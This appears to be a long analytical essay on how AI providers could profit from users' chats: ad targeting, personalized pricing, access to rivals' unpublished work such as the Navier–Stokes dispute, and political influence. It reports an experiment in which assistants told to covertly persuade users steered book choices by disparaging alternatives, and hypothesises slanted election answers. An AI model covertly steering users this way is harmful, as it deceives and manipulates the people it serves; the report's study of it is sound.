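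Published accounts disagree about whether earlier conversations affect which ads ChatGPT users see. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that they do not, "at least not yet". But according to OpenAI's FAQ, since February 2026 ads can be based on past chats, memory and a user's reactions to earlier ads, if ad personalization is on. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so Help Net Security's account fits those countries better than the United States. Users who switch personalization off still get ads based on the current chat.

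Advertisers can also upload their own lists of up to five million email addresses or phone numbers at a time, which OpenAI matches to accounts, according to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*. The advertiser can then restrict a campaign to the people on the list, exclude them, or multiply its bid for them by a factor of 0.1 to 10. Cox found that advertisers could upload Android advertising IDs too. According to the newsletter *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, Cox's test used nobody's personal data, so it confirmed that OpenAI offers this kind of targeting but did not show how well it works.

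An advertiser can target a list only if it has at least 25,000 matched users. If the advertiser excludes one list from another, 25,000 people must still remain, which prevents the advertiser from singling out one person by excluding everyone else. Turning off personalization may not remove someone from these lists. Dellinger (2026) notes in *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads* that the setting only covers past chats, activity and preferences.

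OpenAI promises not to give advertisers users' chats, memories, names or email addresses. Advertisers receive totals, such as views, clicks and sales. But a click can still reveal what a user was discussing. If a chain of clinics asks for its ad to appear in conversations about leaving a hospital job, it can assume that many of the people who click are thinking of leaving. Once a nurse who clicked enters her name on the chain's website, the chain can attach that guess to her. The guess will sometimes be wrong because ads are matched to conversations loosely, but she has disclosed more than she probably realises.

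EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* reports a policy change that lets OpenAI pass identifiers to advertising partners unless users opt out, though it does not authorise selling data. A study by the Spanish research institute IMDEA found that six of nine chatbots passed chat titles or links to outside trackers (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). A title such as "Resignation letter, softer version" would reveal a good deal about a user to a tracking company.

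### What a history adds in the auction

OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but gives no formula. In the usual version, the system multiplies each bid by the ad's expected number of clicks, and the highest score wins. The winner pays only enough per click to match the runner-up's score.

Suppose a clinic chain bids $4 a click and a shop selling nurses' uniforms bids $5. Using only the current chat, the system predicts six clicks per thousand views for the clinic chain's ad and five for the shop's. Multiplying each bid by the predicted clicks gives scores of 24 and 25, so the shop wins. It pays $4.80 a click (24 ÷ 5), which earns the provider $24 per thousand views.

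Now suppose the nurse's past chats show that she wants to leave, and the system raises its estimate for the clinics to nine clicks. The clinics win with a score of 36 and pay $2.78 a click (25 ÷ 9), so the provider earns $25.

In this example, the history changes which ad the nurse sees but brings the provider only 4% more money. Most of the gain goes to the clinics, which get more clicks and pay less for them than they were willing to. If a second chain of clinics also bid for nurses about to resign, the competition would shift more of the gain to the provider. Knowledge of one user's plans is therefore worth most to a provider when several advertisers want to reach the same kind of person.

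### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalize content and ads on its other services, including Facebook and Instagram. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics for ads. It offered no specific opt-out, so the surest way to avoid the change was not to use the assistant.

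Meta's use of AI chats to target ads is a clearer case of a knowledge advantage than ChatGPT's ads are. ChatGPT needs only the current conversation to show a mattress ad below an answer about mattresses, while Meta uses stored information when it shows boots on Instagram to someone who earlier talked to Meta AI about hiking. Meta could still target ads without its chat logs, however, because it already knows a great deal about its users from their behaviour on its apps. It has not published how much the chats improve its predictions.

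Google sells ads in the AI features of its search engine. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that Google had no plans for ads in the Gemini app. Anthropic went further the following month and promised to keep Claude free of ads and its answers free of advertisers' influence. It said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision.

### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

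Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in the week the ad test began and explained why in the *New York Times*. Hitzig objected to building an advertising business on a record of people's fears, relationships and beliefs, which they had confided partly because they thought the assistant had no hidden motive. Hitzig did not argue that ads are wrong in themselves, and acknowledged that AI is expensive to run and that ads can pay for people who could not afford a subscription. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules, but thought the revenue would create strong incentives to loosen them, and compared this with Facebook's abandoned promises about users' control of their data.

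Hitzig proposed other ways to pay for free access or to limit the damage. Businesses that profit heavily from AI could subsidise other users, an independent body could have binding power over how a company uses conversations, or a trust or cooperative could control the data on users' behalf.

OpenAI had already published principles meant to answer such concerns. Under these principles, ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, conversations stay private from advertisers, and users can control personalization and always have some way to avoid ads. OpenAI also says it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

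No public evidence shows that OpenAI has let an advertiser change an answer, but its ad targeting has expanded quickly. In March, early advertisers had to buy ads through phone calls, emails and spreadsheets and received almost no data, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *First ChatGPT Ads Share Little Data To Advertisers* (2026). Seven months later, they could upload lists of people, track sales and pay for ads aimed at likely buyers. This growth fits Hitzig's forecast, but any new advertising business would do the same, and it does not have to lead to broken promises.

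*A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. EMARKETER's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a performance marketing boost* reports that the company projects $100 billion by 2030. Spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, the first figure is about 83 cents per person per year and the second is about $83. OpenAI could get part of the way by adding users, countries and advertisers, but it would probably also have to make each user's attention or intentions much more valuable.

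### The book-shopping experiment

If a company let advertisers influence its assistant's answers, the effect could be large. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

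Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to an assistant built on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the assistant listed a sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally. In the others, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these versions added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another added an instruction to hide the persuasion.

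Afterwards, participants who had noticed any bias named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and participants who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
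| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Instructing the models to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book to 61.2%, redirecting about half of those who would otherwise have chosen something else. Moving from a search page to a chat without this instruction made no significant difference. The five models did not differ significantly.

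Labels helped little. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, although the standard errors are consistent with a true reduction of up to about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not connect them with the assistant's arguments. A label shows which product is sponsored, but not that the assistant has been finding fault with the alternatives.

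The assistant wrote 67 more words about sponsored books than about others, and it added far more caveats to the unsponsored ones. Those caveats and the flat descriptions of unsponsored books predicted people's choices better than praise did, so finding fault was apparently the more effective tactic. The assistant rarely invented claims. The links between tactics and choices are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics, but the results suggest that a regulator who checked only for false claims would miss most of the steering.

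The stakes were low, as the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40 and about two thirds of participants swapped theirs for $1. The share who kept their book did not differ significantly between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, but it may equally show that most participants did not care much which book they got, and such people are easy to steer. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion versions and hardly at all in the search version. People would probably resist more when choosing a mortgage or a hospital job, where being steered would also do them more harm.

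The assistant had only one shopping session and whatever people typed, with no long history of the people it was steering. It tailored its pitch to their requests, and tailoring predicted success, but a provider with no archive could do the same. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence of power from control of the channel, helped by model capability, but almost no evidence of a knowledge advantage.

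The study also did not test the ads that OpenAI sells. ChatGPT's labelled ads, which appear below the answer, are more like the neutral version, which had a small effect. A newer product, Sponsored Agents, is closer to the persuasive versions. It lets people who click an ad talk to an agent sponsored by the business, and OpenAI began testing it in September 2026, according to *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Users choose to start that conversation and should know whose agent it is, but the study's result for labels suggests that knowing this may protect them less than expected.

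### What a long history could add

Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship at random, so the assistant often had to promote a book that did not suit the reader. They expect that an advertiser who could match products to people would do better. Chat histories could help advertisers do this, and perhaps also help them time ads, set prices and find people at weak moments.

OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads as a way to reach people while they are exploring, comparing and deciding. Some early results are encouraging. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer credited to ChatGPT ads than its average for paid search. But OpenAI chose which results to publish, and the ads may not have caused the sales credited to them, since someone about to buy may click an ad and then buy what they would have bought anyway. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads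 Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that agencies were complaining in August that they saw no results.

None of these figures separates the effect of the current chat from that of past chats. Past chats should matter most for slow decisions, such as the nurse's, where the useful time to show an ad may come while she is asking about something else. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparison of what people buy when their past chats influence the ads and when they don't.

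**Price sensitivity.** People sometimes tell an assistant the most they would pay or the least they would accept, which is what a seller or employer would most like to know. Suppose the nurse asks for help negotiating her salary with the clinic. Her letter requests $84,000, but she tells the assistant she would accept $78,000. If the clinic knew this, it could offer $78,000 and save up to $6,000 a year without persuading her of anything.

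Most attempts at *personalized pricing*, charging people different prices according to what a seller knows about them, depend on guesses. Suppose half of a shop's 100 customers would pay $100 for a course and half would pay only $60. The best single price is $60, which brings in $6,000. If the shop could identify everyone correctly, it would earn $8,000. If it guesses right 80% of the time, it earns $7,000, because some people who would pay only $60 see the higher price and leave, while some who would pay $100 are charged $60. At 60% accuracy, the gain disappears. Guesses based on income would often be too weak for this, since Zaman and Garimella found income hard to infer from chats, but a user who states the most they would pay gives the seller much better evidence.

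Sellers can personalize prices using ordinary data. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used a pricing experiment at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter to set prices for its business customers. They estimated that personalized prices would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a group would lose, but more than 60% would pay less. A provider that told sellers the most each person would pay would therefore mostly harm those willing to pay more.

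Sellers can charge shoppers different prices without using their personal data. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and its partners found that the American grocery service Instacart was showing shoppers different prices for the same item at the same store, with gaps of up to 23%. Instacart said the differences came from random tests, not shoppers' personal data, and soon ended the tests.

There is no public evidence that an AI provider has used people's chats to set prices or has sold information about the most they would pay. Advertisers on ChatGPT can bid different amounts to reach different people, but a bid is the advertiser's payment to OpenAI, not the customer's price. An advertiser could probably personalize prices crudely by running two campaigns and offering a discount only in the one aimed at conversations about saving money.

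OpenAI does not allow ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, and it says its checks help keep them out of conversations where users are emotionally vulnerable. Its software has to recognise such conversations to apply these restrictions. The same software could find vulnerable people for an advertiser if the company changed its policy.

The classifier will also miss some sensitive conversations. If all 19,000 conversations per million about relationships or personal reflection were unsuitable for ads, a filter that caught 95% of them would still let through 950. OpenAI's rule concerns where an ad appears, but its FAQ leaves open whether something a user confided in a sensitive chat can influence an ad in an ordinary one the next day.

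There is little evidence that sellers could profit from such moments through an assistant. The bodily signals in Wei and colleagues' headset experiment came from the conversation itself, and nobody seems to have tested whether a stored record of someone's low moods would help a chatbot sell them things.

### Leaving, or paying to avoid ads

A user who dislikes the ads can switch to another assistant, and Anthropic has made its lack of ads a selling point. Few ChatGPT users seem to have left for this reason. ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 1.2 billion a year later, with ads for most of that time, although it might have grown faster without them. Switching also means giving up saved chats and memories, so leaving gets harder as users build up the history that makes them valuable to the provider.

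The threat of users leaving restrains a provider only if they notice something wrong. Users can see labelled ads and would soon complain if a company filled the screen with them. They are less likely to notice hidden steering. When Salvi and colleagues' assistant was told to persuade, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, and this fell to 14.6% when it was also told to hide its intent. A provider that steered covertly would have more to fear from an employee or journalist exposing it than from customers leaving, at least until the story came out.

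Subscriptions reduce a provider's dependence on advertisers, but most people do not pay. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, 35 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 4%, reportedly had Plus or Pro in October 2025. Go subscribers pay but may still see ads. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. If the nurse did this, she would be more likely to reach her message limit halfway through a draft, and ChatGPT might offer her more messages if she turned ads back on.

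## Seeing the unfinished work of rivals, clients and researchers

OpenAI competes with some of its users, though not with the nurse or the clinic she may join, since it does not run hospitals. Programmers write software with tools from companies that also sell software, and mathematicians check drafts with models whose makers publish mathematics. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the resulting conflict of interest. A company can supply the tool someone uses to develop an unpublished idea, train a new model on that material if the user's settings allow it, and then have that model do research independently.

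Suppose a small company uses an assistant to help it write software for planning hospital shifts. The provider could exploit its position in four ways:

- **Reading.** An employee or a program opens the company's chats and copies its design.
- **Spotting demand.** The provider notices that many customers are building shift planners and decides to sell one itself.
- **Training.** The company's code goes into the training data, and the next model writes better shift planners for everyone, including the company's rivals.
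- **Trading.** Someone at the provider learns from the chats that a larger firm is about to buy the company, and bets on the share price.

Reading users' unfinished work normally leaves a record of who opened what, and trading on it leaves a record with a broker. It is much harder to prove that a provider used the work to spot demand, because the provider can say that it got the idea from the news.

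### Facebook, Amazon and Bloomberg

In 2013 Facebook bought Onavo, an Israeli company with a free phone app that sent people's internet traffic through Onavo's servers. Facebook could then see which other apps those people opened and how often. In 2018 a committee of the British Parliament published internal Facebook documents, including Onavo charts that tracked WhatsApp and other messaging apps. According to BuzzFeed News, Facebook's figures showed people sending 8.2 billion messages a day on WhatsApp and 3.5 billion on Facebook's own mobile service. Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014.

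WhatsApp announced its user numbers, so Facebook would have known it was large without Onavo. Facebook learned from Onavo how heavily people used WhatsApp compared with its rivals, and did not need to read any messages to do so.

Amazon sells its own products in the marketplace it runs for other sellers. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing former employees and documents, that staff developing Amazon's own brands had looked at other sellers' sales data. Amazon said that its rules forbade using data on individual sellers and opened an internal investigation. The rules allowed staff to use totals for several sellers. But a small company called Fortem had made nearly all the sales of one product, a car-boot organiser, so the total was practically Fortem's own figure. An AI provider that promises to study only "aggregate" use could have the same problem if one customer dominates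 a line of business.

The European Commission suspected that Amazon was also feeding sellers' data into the automated systems behind its retail decisions. In December 2022 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Amazon and closed the case without finding that the company had broken the law. Amazon promised not to use sellers' non-public data to compete with them, whether through staff or software. A similar rule for AI providers would cover using users' data to spot demand, which a ban on training models with that data does not.

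The financial data company Bloomberg rents terminals to banks and traders and also runs a news agency. Until 2013 its reporters could see when customers had last logged in, how often they used broad functions such as news or messaging, and what they had asked the help desk. The reporters could not see customers' trades or the messages customers sent each other. Goldman Sachs complained after a reporter noticed that one of its partners had not logged in for some time and asked whether the partner had left. Bloomberg withdrew the reporters' access, and its editor-in-chief apologised.

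A login date was enough to suggest that someone had resigned. Bloomberg's customers discovered the practice because a reporter's question revealed it, while the public learned about Onavo and Amazon from leaked or published documents and former employees. So the absence of similar stories about AI providers is only weak evidence that nothing similar has happened.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 *agents*, copies of an unreleased model working together, found the proof in 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

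Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem. On 15 August they obtained a similar result, also with a smooth force, for the simpler Euler equations, which ignore a fluid's internal friction (Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* gives the date). They had not published it when OpenAI began its own attempt on 1 September.

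Buckmaster says the two put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. In a call on 6 September, Buckmaster asked OpenAI's staff whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. By Buckmaster's account, they said the model did not look up user data, but they did not answer the question about training. Buckmaster also found OpenAI's approach suspicious because hardly anyone else was using a smooth force. Buckmaster does not claim to know whether OpenAI used the drafts, and has called for an independent investigation.

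Buckmaster says that during the call, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted Alpöge removed as an author and made a threatening remark about Buckmaster's career. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck apologised for the remark but denies trying to take away credit for Alpöge's own work. None of this shows whether anyone used the drafts.

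The pair's work could have helped OpenAI through rumour, through someone reading the drafts, or through training.

| Route | OpenAI's position | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | Confirms that rumours prompted its attempt | Staff messages showing what the rumours said |
| Reading the drafts | Denies it | Records of access to the chats, and the agents' logs |
| Training on the drafts | First called it unlikely but possible, then denied it for two months of Buckmaster's prompts | Account settings, training data and the dates on which OpenAI collected it |

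Even a vague rumour that a problem has been solved is useful to an AI provider, because it suggests that the problem can now be solved and is worth the expense. OpenAI says it heard that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous maths problems that includes Navier–Stokes, had been solved, and decided to try its new model on all the open ones. Sam Altman said the company was curious whether its models could do it too. OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort. According to Live Science, the mathematician Terence Tao responded that a mere rumour can now set off enough AI-powered work to overtake the original researchers. OpenAI could have done this without any chat logs, because it needed only the rumour, a strong model and a lot of computing power.

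OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to TNW's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. Another OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, said nobody had looked at the pair's prompts.

The similarity in method is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found that work there. The official problem statement also allows a solution with an outside force, and OpenAI says it gave the versions with and without a force to separate groups of agents. For the Euler equations, its agents proved a result without a force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge had used one. This difference counts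 against simple copying, but it does not rule out a hint about which direction was promising. Buckmaster also disputes Altman's claim that the approaches appear to be different.

On 8 September OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI told the *New York Times* the next day that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training.

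The later statement covers the breakthrough of 15 August, probably the most valuable part of the drafts. It does not cover the earlier months of the project, which eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* describes as a year of work, or mention any prompts by Alpöge. OpenAI started training the new model on 28 August, so the dates alone do not rule out that even the August drafts were in the training data. The company may have had a good technical reason for its certainty, such as an earlier data cut-off, but the published quotation does not give one.

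The default that lets OpenAI train on individuals' chats also applies to Codex, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Live Science could not establish whether Buckmaster had an individual or a business account. If both mathematicians had used business accounts or opted out, OpenAI's rules would have kept their drafts out of training.

### Why outsiders cannot settle it

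TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company has released the paper and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. This lets anyone check the proof, but it does not show where its ideas came from. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University urged mathematicians to demand a record, with dates, of the agents, training data and prompts that OpenAI used.

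The agents' logs would show the instructions they received and what they read, but not what the model had learned in training. For that, an investigator would have to search the training data for distinctive passages from the drafts. Finding none would be strong evidence in OpenAI's favour, provided the search could also recognise reworded versions. If the search did find some, the direct test of whether they mattered would be to train a second model without them and see whether it solved the problem. That would be very expensive, and a single run might not settle the question because the agents could find a different proof each time. OpenAI could hardly publish the training data without exposing other users' chats, so an outside investigator would probably have to examine it confidentially.

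A second mathematician, Andreas Thom, has raised a similar concern. In August OpenAI announced ten mathematical results, including one on *non-sofic groups*, a subject in algebra, and acknowledged that this result drew heavily on earlier work by Thom and Gábor Kun. Thom and colleagues had discussed mathematics with ChatGPT before the announcement. According to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), Thom was struck by how well the company knew methods that were neither the most obvious nor the most promising. He says that OpenAI's reply addressed direct access to the chats but not their use in training. He also pointed out that de-identification may remove a mathematician's name but leaves the idea intact.

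Thom's published work could explain much of the similarity, so this case is no easier to settle than Buckmaster's. The published accounts include no evidence for a broader claim by Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter. He told Axios that all the labs read chats and copy ideas every day.

Suspicion alone can change how researchers work. *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026) reports that mathematicians have begun to wonder whether their use of Codex contributed to OpenAI's newer models, and that the fear of being overtaken encourages secrecy. Keeping drafts away from the assistant would prevent the provider from reading them or training on them, but it would not protect a mathematician from rumours. The mathematician would also give up a tool that rivals still use.

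### Do user data keep the leaders ahead?

Training on customers' work could also strengthen a provider even if it took no particular idea from them. A popular assistant collects more conversations, training on them could make it better, and the better assistant could attract more users. A newcomer with few users could then find it very hard to catch up.

OpenAI says that training on people's conversations improves ChatGPT, although it has an interest in persuading users to allow this. The coding company Cursor gave a more concrete example in September 2025. It retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using records of which suggestions people had accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, began training on individual Copilot users' interactions by default in April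 2026, according to *Opting Out of GitHub Copilot Model Training* (2026). It presumably considered the data valuable enough to risk complaints from users.

But a provider may not need much of this data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained an early assistant on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from its own users, with answers and rankings from about 40 contractors. People preferred its replies to those of a model more than 100 times its size. The users' prompts were valuable, but a well-funded rival could pay people to write that many.

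More data also tends to bring smaller and smaller gains. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to D^−0.095, where D is the amount of training text, if nothing else limits the model. Doubling the text cuts the error by about 6%, and using ten times as much cuts it by about 20%. They studied ordinary text rather than chat logs, so the exact figures may not apply to chats. If chats followed a similar curve, though, a smaller provider could make up for having fewer of them with better methods or more computing power.

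Some market evidence supports this. Claude had less than 4% of visits to chatbot websites in January 2026, yet it was already among the strongest models. Visits understate its use because many companies reach Claude through an API, but providers generally don't train on that traffic. The Chinese company DeepSeek had few users in January 2025, when it released a model close to OpenAI's best. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, showed that a provider with hundreds of millions of users can make its model worse by learning from their ratings.

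Evidence from search engines is mixed too. A US court found in 2024 that Google's larger volume of searches helped it improve its results, and later ordered it to share some data with rivals. But Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found little sign that search results got worse when companies kept their logs for a shorter time. Old logs may add little as long as new searches keep arriving.

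The loop is therefore most convincing for products like Cursor's, where people accept or reject suggestions many times an hour and the meaning of each response is clear. It explains less well who has the strongest general model. A mathematician's draft is a different case, because a single unpublished idea could matter more than a million ordinary chats, and a newcomer could not simply hire contractors to produce one.

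### What a ban on training leaves open

OpenAI's business terms rule out training by default, and its programme for researchers gives some academics the same protection, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Such terms address one of the four uses, and whether the others are also prevented depends on the rest of the contract.

The provider still has usage statistics, because it has to measure use to bill customers. Suppose the company with the shift planner paid for 1 billion tokens in January and 8 billion in June. The provider could guess that the planner was selling well, perhaps before any investor knew. The guess could be wrong, because the company might instead have processed a lot of old files or switched to a model that writes longer answers. But the provider could compare the company with dozens of similar customers and see whether the whole market was growing.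 Facebook learned something similar from Onavo.

Providers can also analyse the text without training on it, as Counts and colleagues did with sessions from Microsoft's workplace assistant. The published categories were broad, but narrower ones could show which kinds of software customers were trying to build. A contract that limited the provider to delivering the service would rule out more of this analysis than one that only banned training, if the customer could enforce it.

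Some work also falls outside the contract. API customers can choose to share data with OpenAI, for instance by giving feedback in its testing tool. An employee who pastes company code into a personal account, which has its own settings, could expose work that the employer had paid to protect. The unofficial guide to GitHub Copilot therefore advises people with business subscriptions to check their personal accounts too.

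### Known trades and product decisions

There appears to be no public record of an AI provider, or anyone working for one, trading on what users typed. In the closest known case, *Wired* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information in bets on prediction markets. Nothing in the reports suggests that the information came from users' chats.

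Providers could still profit by trading on what their users reveal. If a lawyer asks an assistant to tidy up a merger agreement, that one conversation may be enough to predict a jump in a share price. Aggregate data can also be valuable. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2018) studied satellite counts of cars parked outside American shops and found that an investor who traded on the counts could have earned 4% to 5% in the three days around a retailer's quarterly results. A provider that saw a sudden rise in people asking how to cancel a company's subscription might have a similar advantage, if its users resembled the company's customers closely enough.

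Providers do base product decisions on chats. Anthropic, for example, used Clio to reduce unnecessary refusals, though this was to improve its own assistant rather than to copy a customer's product. It is harder to tell where the idea for a competing product came from. Anthropic supplies models to Cursor and also sells a rival coding tool, Claude Code. It might have learned from customers' traffic how much programmers wanted such a tool, but it could also have learned this from press coverage of Cursor's rapid growth. No published evidence shows that Anthropic used Cursor's data when it decided to build Claude Code.

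There is one known case of a provider watching a rival develop an unreleased product. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It said it had detected the campaign by one of the companies, MiniMax, before the model being trained was released. Anthropic had worked out from the traffic which company was behind the accounts and which abilities that company wanted to copy. It presented this as a defence against abuse of its service, and the accounts did break its rules.

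A provider can also harm a competitor without learning anything from its traffic. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude it sold to Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf had only a few days to find other suppliers.

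## Political leverage

Ministers, campaigns and newspapers also use AI assistants to write and to think through decisions, and the companies that run them want things from governments, such as contracts and lighter regulation. A provider could use its position to sway public opinion or to learn what political actors are planning. A state could obtain the chat logs or pressure the provider to serve the state's interests.

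### Tilting an election

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election between two candidates, and 2 million of them discuss politics with the same assistant. The provider makes the assistant slightly more favorable to one candidate, and 1% of those 2 million people switch to that candidate. Each of these 20,000 switches takes a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the margin changes by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. Few national elections are that close, but in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million.

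The change in the margin is 2 × the share of voters reached × the share of those reached who switch. If 20% of voters were reached and personalization made the effect 10% stronger, 1.1% of those reached would switch instead of 1%, which would add 0.04 percentage points to the change in the margin.

| Version of the example | Votes switched | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Same slant for all 2 million users | 20,000 | 0.40 points |
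| Personalized slant, a tenth stronger | 22,000 | 0.44 points |
| Same slant, twice as many users | 40,000 | 0.80 points |
| Personalized slant, a tenth as many users | 2,200 | 0.04 points |

Reach matters far more than knowledge here. A provider that lost its logs would keep ten elevenths of the effect in the second row, while a small rival with equally good profiles could do very little. Ben Nimmo, who investigates covert propaganda at OpenAI, made a related point in 2024 about groups the company had banned. KQED reported him as saying that AI helped them write more but did not solve their main problem, which was getting the material in front of people in a credible way. The provider of a popular assistant can already do that.

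The 1% is an assumption. The persuasion experiments measured opinions, donations and petition signatures, not votes, and most of the opinion change faded. The share of voters reached is easier to estimate. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that about 13% of eligible British voters had used chatbots to inform their choice in the 2024 election. The example assumes 20%, all using one company's chatbot, which would have been high for that year but is more plausible now.

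The provider's leaders would also have to accept the risk of getting caught. In May 2025, xAI's assistant Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The episode shows how easily someone inside a company can change what an assistant tells everyone, but it was far too clumsy to win votes. A subtler slant might be an extra caveat about one candidate's tax plan.

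Outsiders can look for subtle slants by asking an assistant the same questions many times. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots and found that they named one of the same two parties as the best match in 56% of cases, whatever the test voter's views. It attributed this to the way chatbots work rather than to deliberate manipulation. Such tests can detect a slant that affects all users, but they would miss one that the assistant showed only to users with certain histories, because a tester's new account has no history.

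So chat logs might help a provider more with secrecy than with persuasion. The hypothetical classifier described earlier found 70% of undecided voters by flagging 22.5% of users. If only undecided voters switch, a provider using it could slant its answers for 450,000 people instead of 2 million and still gain 14,000 votes, or 0.28 points. There would be less than a quarter as many potential witnesses among users, but the provider would also need staff to build the system, and any of them could reveal it.

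A provider could also use its logs to show a friendly campaign what worries voters in a particular place. In a district with 70,000 voters, the example's 20% would be 14,000 people. The sampling error would be about 0.8 points, compared with 4.4 points for a local poll of 500, though the users would still be unrepresentative. Because the ballot is secret, the provider could not check which of its slanted answers had changed a vote unless people told the assistant.

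### Reading political plans

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. According to Antoniuk (2026), *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, they ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names.

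The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create propaganda, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI could read what the operators told their superiors about the fake posts that a social network would have seen.

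One report described how the operators impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

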